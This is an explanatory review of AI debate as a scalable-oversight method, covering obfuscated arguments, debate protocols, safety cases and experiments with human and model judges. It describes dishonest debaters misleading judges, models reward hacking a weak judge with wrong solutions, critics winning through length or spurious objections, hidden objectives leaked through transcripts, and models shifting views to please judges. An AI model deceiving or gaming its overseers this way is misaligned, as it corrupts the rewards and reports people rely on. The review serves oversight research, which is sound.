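Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could then win by explaining that the answer depends on what the man with amnesia would lose, and that thoughtful people disagree about this. She would have to defend that claim. Otherwise, the evasive answer about farming could win just by calling the question deeply personal. Developers would notice if a model always claimed ignorance, but they might not notice when it gave up too early on a particular question.

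### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could expose Alice's contradiction because he could find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the honest side knew that an argument was wrong somewhere but couldn't say where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they constructed one for every physics question they studied.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and is extremely hard to factor. Alice claims it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so he knows one of her statements is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors.

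Now suppose Alice gives a 200-step argument that fish can't suffer, and one step is false. If Bob doesn't know which one, a step he picks at random will be sound 99.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, he and the judge would need to check 190 steps. An honest 200-step argument would look almost the same to the judge.

Such arguments are fairly easy to construct. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim supports her answer, then repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many plausible false claims to build on.

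Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. An experienced philosopher arguing honestly in a debate may have good reason to distrust an argument before she finds the mistake in it, but her distrust will do little to persuade the judge until she can point to the mistake.

### Three protocols and their assumptions

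*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

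The paper presents this as a way to replace very extensive human reflection with a fixed amount of judgment, which would greatly reduce the human effort needed for deliberated scores. However, the method needs arguments that people could in principle check in full, and debaters that can accurately predict how people would judge each step. It also assumes that a person's verdict on a step doesn't depend on what else she has read. A week of deliberation may change how a judge sees the later steps, in which case showing her one step by itself won't reproduce the result of that deliberation.

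People also disagree, so the paper includes a version in which the judge accepts each step with some probability. It requires that

change in the conclusion's probability ≤ K × largest change in any step's probability

and the number of human judgments grows with K². Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 premises, and people accept each with probability 99%. If their verdicts are independent, they accept all 100 with probability 37%. At 98% per premise, this falls to 13%. A one-point change in the premises has moved the conclusion by 23 points, so K is at least 23, and the debate needs over 500 times as many judgments as when K is 1.

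Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, don't require Alice to write out the whole argument. She splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. She then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In a simplified version with one round, her reward for saying "too low" is

(1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false) − Bob's probability

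Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. So Bob can defeat the obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. But if all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

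But Bob could also attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part. Ten independent subclaims at 90% each have only a 35% chance of all being true. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

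Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim. If she has no stable way to split her claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. A revised version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or picks a subclaim at random (with suitable weights) to debate further. If Alice's claim is false, each choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim. After d rounds of splitting, Bob catches her with probability at least

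1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a dishonest debater in a single debate is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates give a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions.

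Philosophy often lacks the required stability. If a valid argument needs all ten of its premises, one false premise defeats it, and ρ is 10. If the limit on ρ were 4, Alice would lose even if every premise were true. A cumulative case fits better, such as the case for pig consciousness from behaviour, anatomy and responses to painkillers. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten thought experiments may all rely on the same intuition, and a judge who examines only one won't notice.

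### From a good game to a safe model

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one and conclude that it isn't strong with current techniques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), their safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

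Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate game, training may never settle on it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should centre on learning.

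Even honest debaters may be unsafe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules while pursuing a hidden objective, for example by disclosing information through the transcript.

### What winning means without ground truth

In the prime-counting game, whether the last number is prime doesn't depend on the judge. A debate about the ethics of eating animals has no such fact for the judge to check, so the winning answer is the one this judge still accepts after hearing the attacks on it, and a different judge might have picked another.

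In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) present debate on questions of value as a way to approximate what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. They warn, however, that this may not be well defined for real people.

An opponent clearly helps against one-sided framing. In the earlier example, a debater defending answer A would gain by pointing out that answer B's opening draws attention away from whether killing harms the animal. If the judge then ignored the framing, A would win by 0.05. An opponent could also respond to a selective list of facts about contented pigs by supplying the facts it left out.

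Barnes and Christiano add two rules that should help with philosophical arguments. A debater can challenge the overall impression that a set of statements gives, even if each statement is true. Debaters can also ask a saved copy of their opponent what it meant by a word such as "harm" in an earlier statement. The copy was saved before the rest of the debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit later arguments.

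A debater can point out the judge's bias too, but this works only if the judge is willing to correct it. Suppose the framing is gone, but a judge who eats meat adds 0.05 to B for its welcome conclusion and takes 0.05 from A. B now leads by 0.05. If she gives up a share r of her bias when A's defender points it out, A's lead becomes

0.05 − 0.10(1 − r)

A wins only if judges give up more than half of their bias. Judges who give up 60% favour A by 0.01, and those who give up 40% favour B by the same margin. Training rewards whichever answer wins, so this small difference between judges could produce models that give opposite answers. Irving and Askell suspect that debate in general amplifies good judgment in judges above some threshold of ability and bias in those below it.

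If judges won't give up a bias, both debaters do best by appealing to it. Suppose judges care more about animals that resemble pets. Bob says that pigs are as affectionate as dogs, and Alice says that fish are nothing like dogs. Neither would gain by calling the resemblance irrelevant. If judges nearly always prefer one conclusion, both debaters may choose it from the start, leaving nobody to defend the other. A developer could assign them opposite sides, but would then reward one of them for defending an answer it may have good reason to think wrong.

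Debate can therefore correct for differences between the debaters, such as one having better facts or a more slanted presentation, but it doesn't reliably correct the judge's own errors. In a comment on the theory, Irving notes that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would examine every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, that larger process may go wrong too, and even a perfect shortcut would reproduce its mistakes.

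Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, look for protocols that can tolerate a limited number of human errors in unknown places. Errors caused by a preference for eating meat would be harder to tolerate, because that preference could affect people's judgments on almost every question about farm animals.

Besides planting errors in arguments, developers can test for bias by varying an irrelevant detail. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. The name shouldn't matter, whoever deserves the job, so they suggest testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce this gap. For philosophy, a developer could give judges the same argument about slaughter, attributed to a farmer in one version and a vegan in the other,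 and ask whether the conclusion follows. If verdicts on the two versions differ less after a debate, the opponent has helped the judges correct at least that bias.

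## Debate experiments with human and model judges

Most debate experiments test whether judges pick the right answer more often after a debate, so they use questions with known answers. In the usual design, the question is about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. This imitates a future in which an AI knows much more than the person overseeing it. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge chooses between the two answers.

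Researchers compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when unaided or with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. In most of these experiments, the adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. Consultancy is a rough model of RLHF, where a person scores an answer without hearing anyone argue against it.

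### Early results

The first trials found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole passage. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about equally well with or without them.

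Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge decide when to end the debate. Judges did better with two skilled human debaters than with one human adviser, but debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no such improvement. In the debates they got wrong, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of cases, stopped after a single round in 25%, and been misled by rhetoric and style in only 8%.

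In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models as debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. This is encouraging because training debaters to win also makes them more persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgments, counting both debates and consultancies. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. Only 5% of the mistakes in debates came from the judge's own intuitions or earlier beliefs, but that share could be higher for questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, because many more people have firm opinions about that than about a story they haven't read.

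*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still tended to beat a single adviser, but by a smaller margin than before, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The researchers also examined 24 debates that their strongest judge model got wrong, 12 about logic problems and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In six of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Debaters could often do the same with philosophical questions. For example, a debater could say that death doesn't "harm" a pig, meaning only that it causes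 no pain.

### Why the early results differ

The information gap explains much of the difference. A debater can help a judge who can't see the story just by quoting it, but when the judge can see everything, the debater has to help the judge reason.

The length of the debate seems to matter less. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Parrish's short exchanges failed and Michael's longer ones succeeded, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

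In Engels, Baek and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better in debates, but more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. Kenton's team found that debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more precisely when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking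 them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Before running any debates, a developer could test this condition on philosophy by checking whether the critic's ratings of arguments are closer to careful experts' ratings than the judge's are.

### Judges with strong beliefs

Two recent trials selected judges by their existing beliefs. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides or one copy advised the judge, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. After the researchers removed poor-quality responses, each method had 448 sessions.

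Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical developments. Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. Some then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single adviser.

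The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after.

| Trial | Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| | Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| | All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Correct general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| | Mistaken general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
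| | All | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Debate produced better results than an adviser in both trials. In the COVID-19 trial, mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser, partly because the adviser made them less accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness (lower is better), was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with an adviser.

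After a debate, prior belief did not clearly predict whether a judge was right. Mainstream judges had 1.10 times the sceptics' odds of a correct verdict, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.71. But the two groups had been almost equally accurate beforehand, at 64% and 62%, so there was little difference for debate to reduce. The groups could also be equally accurate and still disagree, since each could be right about 70% of the claims and make opposite mistakes on the rest.

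The comparison also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman's figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and 37% of the time when it didn't. If an adviser is right with probability s, and judges go on trusting it to the same degree, their accuracy is

0.84s + 0.37(1 − s)

This reaches debate's 70% when s is about 0.7. A more reliable adviser would beat debate, so debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, as is usually the case in philosophy.

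The scientific trial found a larger gain, but its judges' initial accuracy was below chance. Only 92 people were in the main debate condition, and a rough 95% interval for their final accuracy is 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them. Their answer key marks as true the claim that 3D printing has produced human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

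Carro and colleagues then had 127 other judges discuss the debate they had read, in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Sorting judges into groups of three after the fact and weighting their private verdicts by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy. These results are another reason to collect private scores, and a reason not to treat judges' confidence after a discussion as a sign that it helped.

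Model judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, while discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%. A developer who replaces a human panel with copies of one model would therefore lose much of the benefit of having a panel.

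### When one debater uses rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether manipulative arguments still work when an opponent takes part. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

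The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They helped both the debater accusing the guilty suspect and the one accusing the innocent suspect. Only 30% of the people who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. Those who did were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% of the others).

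The design probably makes debate look more vulnerable to manipulation than it is. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges. They also rewrote one side's speeches to be manipulative but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the tricks. In the eating-animals example, answer B's diversion to farming families would be more likely to work if the opponent couldn't respond to it. A fairer test would let the opponent reply to the manipulated speeches.

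Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used the same speaking order in every version, so the true side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

### Training models by debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about hidden passages and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, although training to win could have made the debates less helpful. They also compared these models with others trained as single advisers. In one test, two models each gave a single speech without replying to the other, so the judge saw the same format however the models had been trained. Judges were equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start of training, but later did better with those trained to debate. Apparently, training against an opponent taught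 the models to give judges more useful arguments.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged each solution, either alone or after reading a critic's objections, and its verdict was the reward. In both kinds of training, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

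Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer training on philosophy can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

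But in early runs the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long criticism. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

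A word limit is a bigger problem in philosophy than in mathematics. The example of the man with severe amnesia who enjoys every day fits easily into 150 words, but a careful explanation of why it is relevant to pigs might not. Philosophy also has no answer key, so researchers couldn't use falling accuracy to detect that the critic had started winning with bad objections.

### Debates on questions with no key

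In all of these trials, debaters could help the judge find a fact. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four language models debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the models' stated beliefs, it rated those that didn't as clearer and more relevant. On a question with no answer key, rewarding debate wins could therefore train models differently from rewarding highly rated arguments. When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view if a description of the judge suggested the judge would disagree.

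The trial also shows how a developer can learn something about debates without knowing the answer, by **swapping the sides**. Let w₁ be the share of judges who favour answer A when debater X defends it, and w₂ the share when debater Y does. Then

average support for A = (w₁ + w₂) / 2

effect of the debater = (w₁ − w₂) / 2

If 70% of judges favour position A when debater X defends it against Y, and 40% do when the debaters swap sides, A's average support is 55%, and the result shifts 15 points toward whichever side X defends. A single debate with X defending A would therefore overstate A's support by 15 points.

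In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of each question, and the researchers swapped the order in which the judge read the speeches. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer. If the 24 verdicts were coin tosses, the figure would be about 58%, because one side usually wins slightly more than half. So the verdicts depended much more on the answer than on who defended it. When the second speaker could reply to the first, they had an unfair advantage, which is a reason to have debaters write simultaneously.

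The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a similar design for legal cases. The design randomly assigns model advocates to sides and repeats the procedure 24,000 times, so a judge's preference for one advocate can't simply reflect a preference for one side of the case.

If the result stays the same after swapping, one answer may have better arguments, or the judge may have decided before the debate. Carro's team suspected the latter. The developer can check by asking for a verdict before the debate and by recruiting judges who start on opposite sides.

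That allows her to measure **convergence**. If G is the difference between the shares of two groups that favour an answer, then

convergence = 1 − G after / G before

A value of 1 means the groups end in agreement, 0 means the gap hasn't changed, and a negative value means it has widened.

The 2026 trial makes this calculation possible because the true specific statement always fitted the true general belief. After debates, the gap between the two groups fell from 41.7 points to 25.8, a convergence of 0.38. With a single adviser, the gap barely changed, from 22.9 to 24.0. The debate groups had fewer than 50 people each, so a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 3-point widening to a 35-point narrowing. This is weak but encouraging evidence that debate brings opposing judges closer together.

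Judges can't be expected to converge fully, since reasonable people with different starting beliefs can hear the same evidence and still disagree. Judges can also converge without judging better. If a debater's jargon impressed farmers and vegans equally, but the vegans started further from the debater's position and so could shift more, the gap between the two groups would shrink.

None of the 2025 and 2026 trials with human judges tested whether a verdict still holds after longer deliberation, which is the measure closest to the training proposal. A developer could test this by having one panel score an answer before a debate (F) and after it (B). A separate panel of similar people would deliberate for a week without seeing the debate and then give their own score (D). Over many answers, she could calculate the debate's skill in the same way as a reward model's, with B in place of the model's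 prediction.

Suppose the first panel scores the evasive farming answer at 8 on first reading and 6 after the debate, and the second panel scores it at 5. The debate has reduced the error from 3 points to 1, so its skill on that answer is 1 − 1²/3², or about 0.89. If this held for most answers, developers could use short debates instead of a week of deliberation. The second panel has to be separate because people who had watched the debate might stick to their verdict to be consistent, or remember only the debate's best lines.

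Carro and colleagues tried another check, which doesn't require waiting a week. After a debate on one question, they asked some judges a different question on the same topic. These judges were right 58% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had just seen debated, though this was not reliably above chance. In philosophy, a developer could hold a debate about killing pigs and then ask the judges about killing sheep. If they changed their minds about pigs but not sheep, and couldn't name a relevant difference, something in the debate other than its arguments may have persuaded them.

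All of these measures could give good results even if every judge made the same mistake. Planted errors are a partial safeguard here too. The developer can plant an error in one debater's case and record how often the opponent finds it (f) and how often the judge then accepts the objection (g). The debate exposes the error with probability f × g. If the opponent finds 90% of errors but judges accept only half of those objections, debate catches 45%, and training a better critic can raise that to at most 50%. In the 2024 logic debates, judges often missed flaws that had already been shown to them.
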